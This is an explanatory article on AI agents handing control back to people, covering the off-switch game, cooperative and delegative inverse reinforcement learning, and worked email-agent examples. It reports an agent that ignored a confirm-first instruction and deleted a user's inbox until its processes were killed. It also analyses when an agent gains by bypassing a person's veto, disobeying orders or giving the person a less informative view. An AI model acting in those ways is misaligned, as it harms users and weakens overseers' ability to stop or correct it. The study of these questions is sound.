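# Partial automation with human handback: when an agent yields control to a person, and what it learns from the person's actions

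## How control passes between an agent and a person

In partial automation with human handback, an automated system, usually called an *agent*, acts by default and a person takes control at certain moments. Driver-assistance systems, robots and software assistants all work this way to some degree. Some agents also treat what the person does while in control as evidence of what the person wants, so an intervention both resolves the immediate situation and changes how the agent behaves afterwards.

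For example, an owner tells her email agent to clear her inbox. It deletes newsletters and expired offers without asking. Then it reaches a three-year-old thread with a former landlord about a deposit. The thread looks like clutter, but she may need it in a dispute, and deletion is permanent. The agent stops, shows her the thread and leaves the choice to her. She keeps it. Control then returns to the agent, which now treats it as more likely that she wants to keep old correspondence about money. When it reaches a similar thread with an insurer, it leaves that one alone.

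In February 2026, an agent acted without asking Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, although she had told her agents to confirm with her before acting. They ran on OpenClaw, autonomous-agent software that she had installed on a home computer. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same workflow had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but that in her real inbox the agent lost the instruction and deleted everything. Yue could not stop it from her phone. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* describes a screenshot in which she tells the agent that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the host machine.

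### Handback, takeover and return

Control passes from the agent to the person in either a *handback*, which the agent starts, or a *takeover*, which the person starts. In the *return* that follows either one, control passes back to the agent. The landlord thread is a handback. It would have been a takeover if the owner had been watching the screen and had seized the mouse as the agent selected the thread.

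Approving single steps gives a person less control than a handback does. The agent proposes one action, the person answers yes or no, and the agent carries on without her ever taking over. The agent also learns less from her answer. If she refuses a deletion, it doesn't know whether she would have archived the thread or forwarded it to a lawyer. A shutdown goes further than a handback and stops the agent until somebody restarts it. The agent can infer that the person wanted it to stop, but not what she would have done instead. Yue had asked to approve single steps and ended up shutting the agent down.

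Commercial products mix these forms. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 agent systems and separated interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, where the user works directly in the agent's environment. Feng and colleagues point out that the value of either depends on what happens to actions already under way. An agent may abort at once, finish the current step, or need some way to roll back what it has just done. Some of the systems also had a "watch mode", in which the agent keeps working on a sensitive page, such as a bank's website, but requires the user to look on. The agent keeps control in this mode, and Feng and colleagues warn that a user who only has to watch may stop paying attention. Other systems let the user write rules for when the agent must seek approval. Yue's instruction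 was a rule of this kind, and it protected her only while the agent retained it.

### Who decides when control passes

Research on robots that learn from corrections sorts designs by who decides when the person takes over. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) calls a design human-gated if the person decides when to step in, and robot-gated if the robot decides when to ask for help. Since many agents are not robots, *agent-gated* is a better general term than robot-gated. Human gating requires the person to watch the whole time, which becomes impractical when a few people look after many machines. Agent gating frees the person to do other work, but it relies on the agent to notice when it needs help.

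*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives formal definitions that help show why that drawback can be serious. In a human-gated design, the person applies a rule $I(s, a_r, a_h)$, which equals 1 if she takes control and 0 if she does not. The rule depends on the situation $s$, the agent's intended action $a_r$ and the action $a_h$ that she would take herself. In an agent-gated design, the rule is $I(s, a_r)$, which leaves out the person's action because the agent has to decide whether to ask before it knows what she would do. The email agent cannot check its plan for the landlord thread against the owner's wishes, because it would have to ask her what they are.

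Agent-gated designs therefore use a stand-in, commonly novelty. The designers train several copies of the policy on different samples of the person's past behaviour, and the agent asks for help where the copies disagree. Cai and colleagues show a case in a driving simulator where this measure gave no warning when the car in front turned suddenly and the human supervisor judged that she had to intervene, but signalled a need for help on a curve that the agent was already handling well.

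Deciding when to take control back is easier for the agent than deciding when to hand it over, because it can compare the person's actions with what it would have done. In ThriftyDAgger, the agent hands over control if the situation is novel enough or if the estimated risk of failing at the task is high enough. It takes control back only if its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk has fallen below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two risk thresholds helps keep control from switching back and forth repeatedly, just as a similar gap keeps a thermostat from clicking on and off around a single temperature.

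Frequent switching matters because each switch costs attention. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

$$B = C \cdot (L + I),$$

where $C$ is the expected number of switches to human control, $L$ is the time lost in switching there and back, and $I$ is the expected number of actions that the person takes per intervention. Suppose that switching costs the inbox owner as much time as eight actions. Twenty handbacks of two actions each give a burden of 20 × (8 + 2) = 200. If the agent saves up its questions and asks them in five batches of eight, she takes the same forty actions for a burden of 5 × (8 + 8) = 80.

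An agent that never asks a person for help can accumulate errors over a long task. Shyamal Anadkat, formerly an applied AI engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that a system with 95 per cent accuracy on single steps becomes chaotic over a 20-step workflow. If the errors are independent, all 20 steps go right only about 36 per cent of the time.

In the agent-gated setting of *LazyDAgger* (2021), the robot decides both when to request help and when it no longer needs it. The setting assumes that the task can pause in between, which is more realistic for handling email than for driving on a motorway. *BlenDAgger* (2026) has no gate and mixes the person's corrections with the robot's own actions, so both steer at once. Work on agents that learn from a teacher's advice has parallel terms. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) distinguishes between advice that the teacher starts,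 advice that the student starts, and advice that either can start.

### What the agent infers

A *state* is the situation at one moment, here the contents of the inbox and anything else relevant to the task. An *action* is something the agent or the person can do in that state, such as deleting a thread. A *policy* is a rule that says what to do in each state, and a *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how good it is for the person. The states, the actions, the reward function and the probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that collects as much reward as possible, usually by trial and error.

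The email agent doesn't have its owner's reward function, and she could hardly write it down. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer in The Gradient, recounts that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem in 2000 and immediately met its main difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy equally good. The owner may have kept the landlord's thread because she likes to keep records, because she has a pending dispute with the landlord, or only because "keep" was the quicker button. Imitation learning avoids the difficulty by copying what the person did without inferring why, but a copied action gives little guidance when the next case looks different.

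Takeovers and handbacks are one of several ways an agent can learn from a person. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020) compares interventions, in which the person stops a bad action and shows a better one, with demonstrations, in which the person performs the whole task, and evaluations, in which the person only judges what the agent did. Demonstrations require the most effort from the person and give no protection when the agent later meets a state they did not cover. Evaluations require the least effort and work even for tasks the person cannot perform, though the agent may struggle to tell which of its actions a judgement refers to.

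To turn any of this into revised beliefs, an agent can use *Bayesian updating*. It starts with a probability for each hypothesis about the person's goals, multiplies it by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what the person then did, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For that it needs to know how likely a person with given goals is to choose each action. People make mistakes, so the usual assumption is that they are *noisily rational*: they choose better options more often than worse ones, and costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. The standard formula is

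$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_R(s,a')}},$$

where $Q_R(s,a)$ is the total value, according to the reward function $R$, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well from then on. The sum runs over all available actions. The number $\beta$ measures reliability: at zero the person picks at random, and as it grows she almost always picks the best option.

Suppose the agent is unsure whether the owner wants to keep old correspondence about money, such as the landlord thread. If she does, keeping the thread is worth 2 units more than deleting it. If she doesn't, deleting it is worth 1 unit more. The agent initially assigns a 30 per cent probability to her wanting such correspondence. Acting alone, it would delete the thread, because the expected advantage of keeping it is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 units.

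The agent hands over control instead, and the owner keeps the thread. With $\beta = 1$, an owner who wants such correspondence keeps it 88 per cent of the time, and one who does not keeps it by mistake 27 per cent of the time. The probability that she wants such correspondence therefore rises from 30 per cent to 0.3 × 0.88 / (0.3 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.27), or about 58 per cent. If the stakes are the same for the insurer's thread, keeping it now has an expected advantage of about 0.75.

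How much the click changes the probability depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 3$ the same click would raise it to 90 per cent, and with $\beta = 0$ it would leave it at 30. An agent that overestimates how carefully its owner acts will read too much into a hasty click. A takeover also provides information through its timing, since the person chose the moment, and what the agent infers from that timing depends on its model of why people take over.

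### Regret and traps

*Regret* measures how much worse an agent does than a chosen standard, such as the person's own performance or the best possible policy. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines it as the expected total reward of an optimal policy minus that of the agent's policy in the same environment. An agent that learns from its errors makes fewer of them over time, so its regret grows more and more slowly.

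That pattern fails where there are *traps*, states from which the lost value can never be recovered. In Kosoy's minimal example, an agent earns 1 unit each round it takes action *a*, but if it ever takes action *b*, it moves permanently to a state where it earns nothing. In a second possible world, the two actions swap roles. An agent that does not know which world it is in cannot safely find out, because trying either action may trap it. Whatever it does, in at least one of the two worlds it loses 1 unit every round forever. Many theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that traps do not exist or that the world resets after each attempt.

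Under Kosoy's strict definition, a trap must cause a loss that keeps accruing. Losing an archive that the owner needs every working day would count, but losing one email thread would not if the loss is fixed, because the average loss per round approaches zero over a long enough run. The looser definition, a permanent loss of value, covers both. Design can also remove a trap. If deleted mail stays in a bin for thirty days, the owner can restore it, provided that she notices the mistake in time.

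If a trap remains, someone has to know about it beforehand. In Kosoy's model, that is the person, called the advisor. The agent has one extra action, which is to delegate. When it does, the advisor acts in its place, and the agent observes the advisor's action and the result.

### Origins

Engineers were the first to study such arrangements. From the 1960s, Thomas Sheridan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed supervisory control, in which a person gives a remote machine its goals, monitors it and steps in when something goes wrong. In 1978, Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation whose middle levels distinguish a machine that waits for approval from one that acts unless a person vetoes it in time. This work mainly concerned how to divide tasks between people and machines.

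Machine learning researchers added the idea that the machine could learn from the help it received. The doctoral thesis *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (Clouse, 1996, University of Massachusetts Amherst) set out to combine learning from a trainer with learning from reward. Kosoy credits a 1997 technical report by Clouse with the "ask for help" setting, in which the learner can ask the trainer to choose an action.

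Around 2016 and 2017, researchers linked handing over control to inferring human goals. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell wrote *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which Hadfield-Menell discussed on the podcast AXRP (2021). The paper treats the person and the agent as players with a shared reward function that only the person knows, so the person has a reason to teach and the agent has a reason to watch. The same four then wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, about an agent that can let the person switch it off. Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) treated delegation to an advisor as a special case of the cooperative model.

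### Where designs differ

Current designs differ on when control should pass and what the person's action means, and each answer affects the other. If the owner is watching the screen and lets a deletion go through, her silence is some evidence that she did not mind, but it is no evidence if the agent runs unwatched overnight.

There are four views on these questions. The first is that an agent unsure of a person's goals should let her decide, because her choice reflects knowledge the agent lacks. The second is that the agent should hand over control before making a mistake that nobody can undo, but may make ordinary mistakes and learn from them. The third is that the person watching should decide when to take over, because she can catch errors the agent can't detect. The fourth is that a person's power to interrupt the agent should not depend on the agent's beliefs about her goals. On this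 view, the email agent should stop when its owner tells it to, even if it is certain that she wants the thread deleted.

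## The view that an agent unsure of a person's goals should let the person decide

An agent that knows less than a person about what she wants can often serve her better by letting her choose. Two mathematical models from the University of California, Berkeley, build on this idea. One describes a person and an agent who work together when only the person knows the goal. The other shows when such an agent should let her overrule it. In both models, the agent defers when it calculates that her choice will turn out better for her than its own best guess, without a built-in rule to defer.

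### A shared reward that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game with two players, a person and an agent:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states, $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions available to the person and to the agent, and $T$ gives the probability of each next state once both have acted. The reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ depends on a parameter $\theta$ in the set $\Theta$, which represents the person's preferences. $P_0$ gives the starting probabilities of the states and of $\theta$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count.

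At the start, only the person learns $\theta$. In each round, both players see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the agent a reason to learn.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning leaves out this incentive to teach. It assumes that the person does her task as efficiently as she can, as though nobody were watching. But making coffee quickly is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would stop to show the robot where the spare beans are. A simpler flaw is that a robot which adopted the person's inferred reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by making the robot's objective to maximize her reward.

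In one example of teaching, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1 - \theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.52, she slightly prefers paperclips, and if she thinks only of her own round, she makes two of them. If the robot began by treating all values of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, it then concludes that $\theta$ is above one half, uses the average of the remaining values, 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each and the robot understands the signal, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 in her own round and gains 3.2 in the robot's.

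The signal works only if both players interpret it the same way. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, studied a related case in which the person is still learning which option is best. If she uses her actions purely as messages, the pair can learn as well as possible, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the agent decodes the messages differently from how she encoded them.

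Games in which two players hold different information are usually very hard to solve. Here only $\theta$ is private, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could rewrite the game as a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state. They also proved that an optimal pair of policies exists that depends only on the current state and the agent's probabilities for $\theta$. In principle, then, an email agent that keeps its probabilities about its owner's preferences up to date does not need a record of her every click. The rewritten problem can still be too large to solve exactly.

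### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) reduce the problem to one round. The agent is considering one action, such as deleting the landlord's thread. The action has a value $U$ to the person, which she knows and the agent does not. The agent moves first, and can act without asking her, propose the action and wait for her response, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

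| Agent's move | Payoff if the person would switch it off | Payoff if the person would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for her | 0 | $U$ |
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The off-switch game lets the agent bypass the person because it is meant to measure the agent's incentive to accept oversight, as Hadfield-Menell explained to Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP. Despite its name, the game covers any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a person, as Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*.

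Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she lets the action go ahead when its value is $U$. If the agent waits, the result is $U$ with that probability and 0 otherwise, so the expected value of waiting is $E[\pi(U)U]$. If it does not wait, it should act when $E[U]$ is positive and switch itself off when $E[U]$ is negative, which gives $\max\{E[U], 0\}$. The incentive to defer is the difference:

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)U] - \max\{E[U], 0\}$$

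A perfectly rational person lets the action go ahead whenever $U$ is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Write $G$ for the expected gain from the cases where the action helps her and $L$ for the expected loss from the cases where it harms her, so that $E[U] = G - L$. A rational person lets through only the helpful cases, so waiting is worth $G$. The incentive becomes

$$\Delta = G - \max\{G - L, 0\} = \min\{G, L\}.$$

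Neither $G$ nor $L$ can be negative, so asking a rational person never lowers the expected value. If the agent gives any probability to both help and harm, asking is strictly better than not asking, even if the agent is almost sure the action is good. This is Theorem 1 of *The Off-Switch Game*.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the theorem to a standard result about the value of information. Free information cannot make a decision worse on average, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. In the off-switch game, the person's response reveals whether $U$ is positive or negative, and the right choice depends only on that. An agent that maximises the person's reward loses nothing when the person stops a harmful action, so it has a positive reason to keep the switch working. Utility indifference, an earlier proposal, aims only to ensure that the agent gains nothing by either keeping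 or disabling the switch.

Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that the landlord's thread is clutter and deleting it is worth +2, and a 0.1 probability that the owner needs it in a dispute and deleting it is worth −10. Keeping it is worth 0. If the agent deletes the thread without asking, the expected value is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8. If it asks a rational owner, she approves the deletion in the first case and stops it in the second, so the expected value is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The difference, $\Delta$ = 1.0, is the expected loss that her veto prevents.

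The result depends on how her response is related to $U$. If the agent thinks that she approves with a fixed probability $p$ whatever the deletion is worth, then waiting is worth $pE[U]$, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. A rational owner approves 90 per cent of deletions like this one, and asking her is worth 1.8. A device that approves 90 per cent of them at random gives only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, less than deleting the thread straight away. Asking the owner is worth more, though she refuses just as often, because her refusals fall on the harmful deletions.

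### Mistakes and interruptions

People are not perfectly rational. Suppose that the owner gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, whichever answer is right. Asking her is now worth 0.9 × (1 − $\varepsilon$) × 2 − 0.1 × $\varepsilon$ × 10 = 1.8 − 2.8$\varepsilon$, so

$$\Delta = 1.0 - 2.8\varepsilon.$$

Asking benefits the agent only if the person's error rate $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.36. The agent gains 0.72 by asking if she errs one time in ten, but loses 0.4 if she answers by tossing a coin.

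Wängberg and colleagues let the error rate depend on whether the action is good or bad. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the probability that the owner blocks a harmless deletion and $\varepsilon_2$ the probability that she approves a harmful one. In the example, $\Delta = 1.0 - 1.8\varepsilon_1 - 1.0\varepsilon_2$. If she approves everything without reading it, $\varepsilon_1 = 0$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 1$, so $\Delta = 0$ and asking her gives the same result as not asking.

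Interruptions also take up her time. If $c$ is the value she loses to each one, then $\Delta = 1.0 - 2.8\varepsilon - c$. With $c$ = 0.3, asking is worthwhile only if her error rate is below 25 per cent. If a newsletter has one chance in a thousand of being something she needs, and the stakes are otherwise the same, asking a perfectly rational owner gains only 0.01 before subtracting $c$. The email agent is therefore right to delete newsletters without asking if $c$ is more than 0.01.

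Letting a person decide may require effort from her to work out what she wants. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that thinking about one's own goals takes time and can be psychologically demanding, so even an ideal agent would not learn a person's preferences completely. *The Oversight Game* (2025) assumes that human capacity is limited and examines when to use it. In its model, the agent neither learns a reward function nor relies on uncertainty about one.

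An agent that is certain of $U$ has nothing to learn from asking, so the person's answer can only leave the result unchanged or introduce a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that such an agent has a reason to bypass the person unless she is perfectly rational. Overconfidence has a similar effect. Suppose the agent puts the probability of a dispute at 1 per cent when it should be 10 per cent. It then calculates $\Delta$ as 0.1 − 2.08$\varepsilon$, so an error rate of 5 per cent is enough to stop it from asking. If the owner actually errs 10 per cent of the time, the agent deletes the thread, which has a true expected value of 0.8, when asking would have had an expected value of 1.52.

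So far the owner has been as likely to err over a ruinous deletion as over a trivial one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a noisily rational person, who errs less often when more is at stake. With $\beta$ again as her reliability, the earlier formula reduces, for a choice between yes and no, to

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta U}}.$$

The paper's formula uses the reciprocal of reliability, $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. At a reliability of 1, the owner approves 88 per cent of harmless deletions and almost no harmful ones, and $\Delta$ is about 0.79. Asking stops being worthwhile when her reliability falls to about 0.13. At that point she gets about 41 per cent of her answers wrong, more than the 36 per cent that the agent could tolerate when every answer was equally likely to be wrong. An owner who is careless about small matters may still be worth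 asking if she is more careful about large ones.

If the agent's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ measures how much more likely she is to approve as the action gets better, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the agent's best guess. The subtracted term is what the agent would lose if she overruled it at random. The other term is what the agent gains because her decisions depend on $U$, and it grows with the agent's uncertainty. If the person is rational and $U$ has a mean of 1, raising its standard deviation from 1 to 2 increases $\Delta$ from about 0.08 to about 0.40.

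Under the formula, the agent should not ask when it has little doubt and the person is unreliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and a toddler is unlikely to understand a fault in its driving or respond to it properly. They conclude that a responsible designer would not give the toddler a way to turn the car off. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the argument can extend to adults, because someone who has to turn her attention back to driving may at first do worse than the car's best guess.

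Designers might make an agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants so that it asks more often. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, added uncertainty strengthened the incentive to ask but, beyond a point, reduced the value the agent produced. The loss was steeper when the agent had more actions to choose from, since an agent with only a vague idea of the person's preferences also makes poor proposals. Ideally, an agent would be exactly as uncertain as its evidence justifies, but such an agent is difficult to build. Hadfield-Menell told Filan in 2021 that the statistical methods of the time could not track uncertainty about goals well enough for highly advanced systems.

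The model also makes the person the agent's only source of information about $U$. If the agent could find the same information elsewhere, it might disable the switch, look for the information and decide alone. The email agent might search the owner's other messages for signs of a dispute. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the lack of another source as a condition for deference, along with calibrated uncertainty and informative interventions by the person. These conditions can also weaken as the agent learns the person's goals and has less left to ask about.

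### Learning from earlier choices

The off-switch game takes the agent's beliefs as given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a step in which the agent forms them. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message to another, who then acts on it. Here the message is a record of the person's choices. In one example, she compares several pairs of risottos that differ in the amount of butter and says which of each pair she prefers. The agent infers how much she likes every amount using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that produces both an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. It can then serve a new recipe, keep to her usual one or leave the decision to her.

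The person in this model is boundedly rational. Each time she chooses, random noise affects how good each option seems to her, so she often confuses options of similar value and rarely confuses very different ones. The best move for the agent depends on whether she is noisy and whether the agent is uncertain:

| | Rational person | Boundedly rational person |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent certain of her utility** | Deferring is never worse than deciding alone | Deferring is never best |
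| **Agent uncertain** | Deferring is always best | Deferring is best if the uncertainty is large enough relative to the noise |

An agent will therefore defer to a fallible person only if it is uncertain about the person's goals, but that uncertainty is not always enough. Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a person who makes no random errors but cannot distinguish two options whose values are close.

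Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which an agent learned from 30 noisy choices. An agent that kept only the most probable utility function never deferred. This follows from the theorem, so the simulations are not independent evidence for it. Three methods of differing accuracy led to similar decisions, which suggests that the measure of uncertainty need not be very precise. Benavoli and colleagues liken an ordinary neural network to the agent that never deferred, and they recommend methods that represent uncertainty. Their objection applies to networks that give a single estimate with no measure of confidence. Some robot designs keep at least a rough measure by training several copies of a network and checking where they disagree.

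If sending messages carries any penalty, an agent that is certain of a person's goals never defers to her, even if she is rational, because it already knows the answer. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that someone who values the off switch should not penalise the agent for contacting her. But an agent that ignores the burden of its questions will ask too many, and she may start approving everything without reading it.

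Some choices only look like mistakes. The landlord's thread might contain both useful evidence and painful memories, and the owner may be unable to say which matters more. If the agent allows her only to keep or delete such threads, she may keep one this week and delete a similar one next week. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that forcing a person to choose between options she cannot compare makes her look boundedly rational to the agent, which then has less reason to ask her. They propose dropping the assumption that she can rank every pair of options. An email program could do this by adding an "I can't decide" button.

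### When the agent knows things the person does not

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows, but an email agent that has read ten years of messages may know much that its owner has forgotten. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side its own partial view of the situation and shows that the agent may then do best by sometimes bypassing the person, even one who is perfectly rational.

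In their File Deletion example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following payoffs.

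| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0, the person expects an average of −1 from running the code, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she expects an average of +2, so she agrees. Since each version is equally likely, the expected payoff is 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then gives +3 or −1. When the assistant asks, the person can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Any policy in which the assistant always asks has a lower expected payoff, even though the person never makes a mistake given what she knows.

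Part of the gain comes from what she learns from the request itself. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would run the code only when it matched her system, and the expected payoff would rise to (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. The assistant would then lose nothing by always leaving the decision to her. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal arrangement in which it always defers. They also prove that if the person can communicate everything she has observed, there is an optimal arrangement in which the agent never defers.

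Between these extremes, better communication can make the agent defer less, even though a larger set of possible messages never lowers the best payoff the pair can reach. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the agent one extra message changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking. They also find cases in which taking messages away from the person makes the agent defer less. Changing the available messages adds or removes ways for the pair to coordinate, and the best one available may have the agent ask less often.

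Giving the person more information can have the same effect. One variant has three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the person can see only the first digit, the assistant always asks. If she can see the full number, the assistant's best policy is to run one type of code without asking. Her expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she makes fewer of the decisions.

These calculations assume that the person works out why the agent asked, but many people will just answer the question. Garber and colleagues therefore also model a person who infers nothing from the request. They find that giving her more information can lower the payoff, so an agent that maximised the payoff could have an incentive to give her a less informative view.

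The examples are small, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also assume a single round, no penalty for consulting the person, and a payoff that the two sides share. But a single counterexample refutes the idea that a well-intentioned agent will always defer to a rational person. The result about full communication is probably the most useful one for a designer. If the email agent knows that the landlord's thread holds the only signed copy of the inventory, it should say so when it asks.

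### From a veto to a handback

In all these models, the person can only allow or stop what the agent proposes. Benavoli and colleagues describe deferring as letting her take back full control, but their game still gives her only a veto. After a handback, she can take any action available to her. If each action $a$ has a value $U_a$, and she chooses it with probability $\pi(a \mid U)$, where $U$ now stands for the whole list of values, the incentive to hand over becomes

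$$\Delta = E\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid U)\, U_a\right] - \max_a E[U_a].$$

A rational person picks the best action in each case, so the first term is $E[\max_a U_a]$. Handing over to her still cannot lower the expected value. Handing over is also worth at least as much as offering her a veto, because she can do whatever the agent would have proposed, or do nothing.

Suppose the thread could also go to the owner's lawyer. Forwarding it is worth +4 if there is a dispute and −1 if there is not, because she pays for advice she doesn't need. The agent would not forward the thread on its own, since the expected value is 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5. After a handback, a rational owner deletes the thread when it is clutter and forwards it when there is a dispute, for an expected value of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2. This is 0.4 more than the 1.8 from a veto over deletion, because she can take an action that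 the agent had no good reason to suggest.

This gain must be weighed against the extra work of taking control. If taking control requires over 0.4 more effort from her than answering yes or no, the agent should offer her a veto instead. Her mistakes can also be worse when she has full control. With a veto, the outcome is either the agent's proposal or nothing, but with full control she might send the thread to the landlord by accident.

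A person's errors are also harder to model when she has many options. Wängberg and colleagues represent a fallible person as someone who sometimes picks the option that is worst for her, which Benavoli and colleagues find counterintuitive. With two options, this covers every mistake, because the wrong option is always the worst one. With many options, the agent needs to know which mistakes she is likely to make.

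Hadfield-Menell and Smitha Milli studied a game that comes closer to a handback. In each round, the person tells the agent which of ten actions to take, and the agent can obey or do something else. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that in this game, an agent that weighs her orders against what it has learned about her does better than one that always obeys, provided that its model includes everything she cares about. His dissertation shows that an agent that always obeys copies her mistakes, so an agent can outperform her only by sometimes disobeying.

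If the model leaves out something she cares about, the same agent can become confidently wrong. It may disobey in the very first round, because the action she names looks worse than another in every respect the agent can represent. Hadfield-Menell shows that an agent with an incomplete model continues to take suboptimal actions with some probability indefinitely. Irrelevant features do little damage, since the agent eventually learns to disregard them.

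An email agent might judge threads by sender, age and size but have no way to represent a legal dispute. If its owner keeps an old thread from her landlord because of such a dispute, her choice looks like a mistake to the agent. It cannot overrule her during the handback, because she is the one acting, but once it has control again, it deletes her insurer's thread about the same dispute.

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that weighing a person's orders makes sense where designers have done a good job of identifying what matters, as he presumed they roughly had for self-driving cars. Elsewhere, he favoured general deference for a long initial period. An agent that considers a much wider range of possible reward functions would defer this way without a separate rule, because it would need more evidence before departing from its owner's orders. The owner would have to supply that evidence, and until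 she did, the agent would save her little work.

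## The view that an agent should hand over before a mistake that cannot be undone

Another view is that an agent should hand over only when a decision could cause a permanent loss. An agent that asks whenever it is unsure of a person's goals will ask about many things that hardly matter. If the email agent files a newsletter in the wrong folder, its owner can move the newsletter, and the agent can do better next time. If it is about to purge an archive that she uses every day, it should hand over first. Researchers have built several algorithms on this view and proved limits on how much value the agent loses and how often it asks. These guarantees depend on how well the person avoids permanent losses when she is in control.

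### Trial and error, and its opposite

Kosoy notes that learning algorithms with good guarantees across a wide range of environments keep exploring at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. Some theorists leave this damage out of the score by dividing time into episodes and comparing the agent, in each episode, with the best that anyone could do from the agent's current situation. An email agent that purged the archive on Monday could then get a perfect score on Tuesday if it did as well as possible with an empty archive. Practice in a simulator helps only if the simulator reproduces the dangers of the real task, which is hard to ensure for surgery or a spacecraft.

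An agent that assumes the worst about every untried action has the opposite problem. It cannot rule out that sorting the post will cause a disaster, so it never sorts it and never learns that sorting is harmless. Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this "Bayesian paranoia" and uses handbacks to avoid both problems.

### An advisor who knows the goal

In delegative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent knows neither the reward function nor how the environment works, and the advisor knows both. The agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which describes a possible environment and a possible reward function, and gives each one a probability. It then repeats four steps:

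1. For each action, the agent calculates the expected loss compared with the best action available, averaged over its hypotheses. The loss includes all later consequences.
2. If some action has an expected loss below a threshold, the agent takes it.
3. If no action does, the agent hands over to the advisor.
4. The agent updates its probabilities on what it has observed, including any choice by the advisor, and discards any hypothesis that has become too unlikely.

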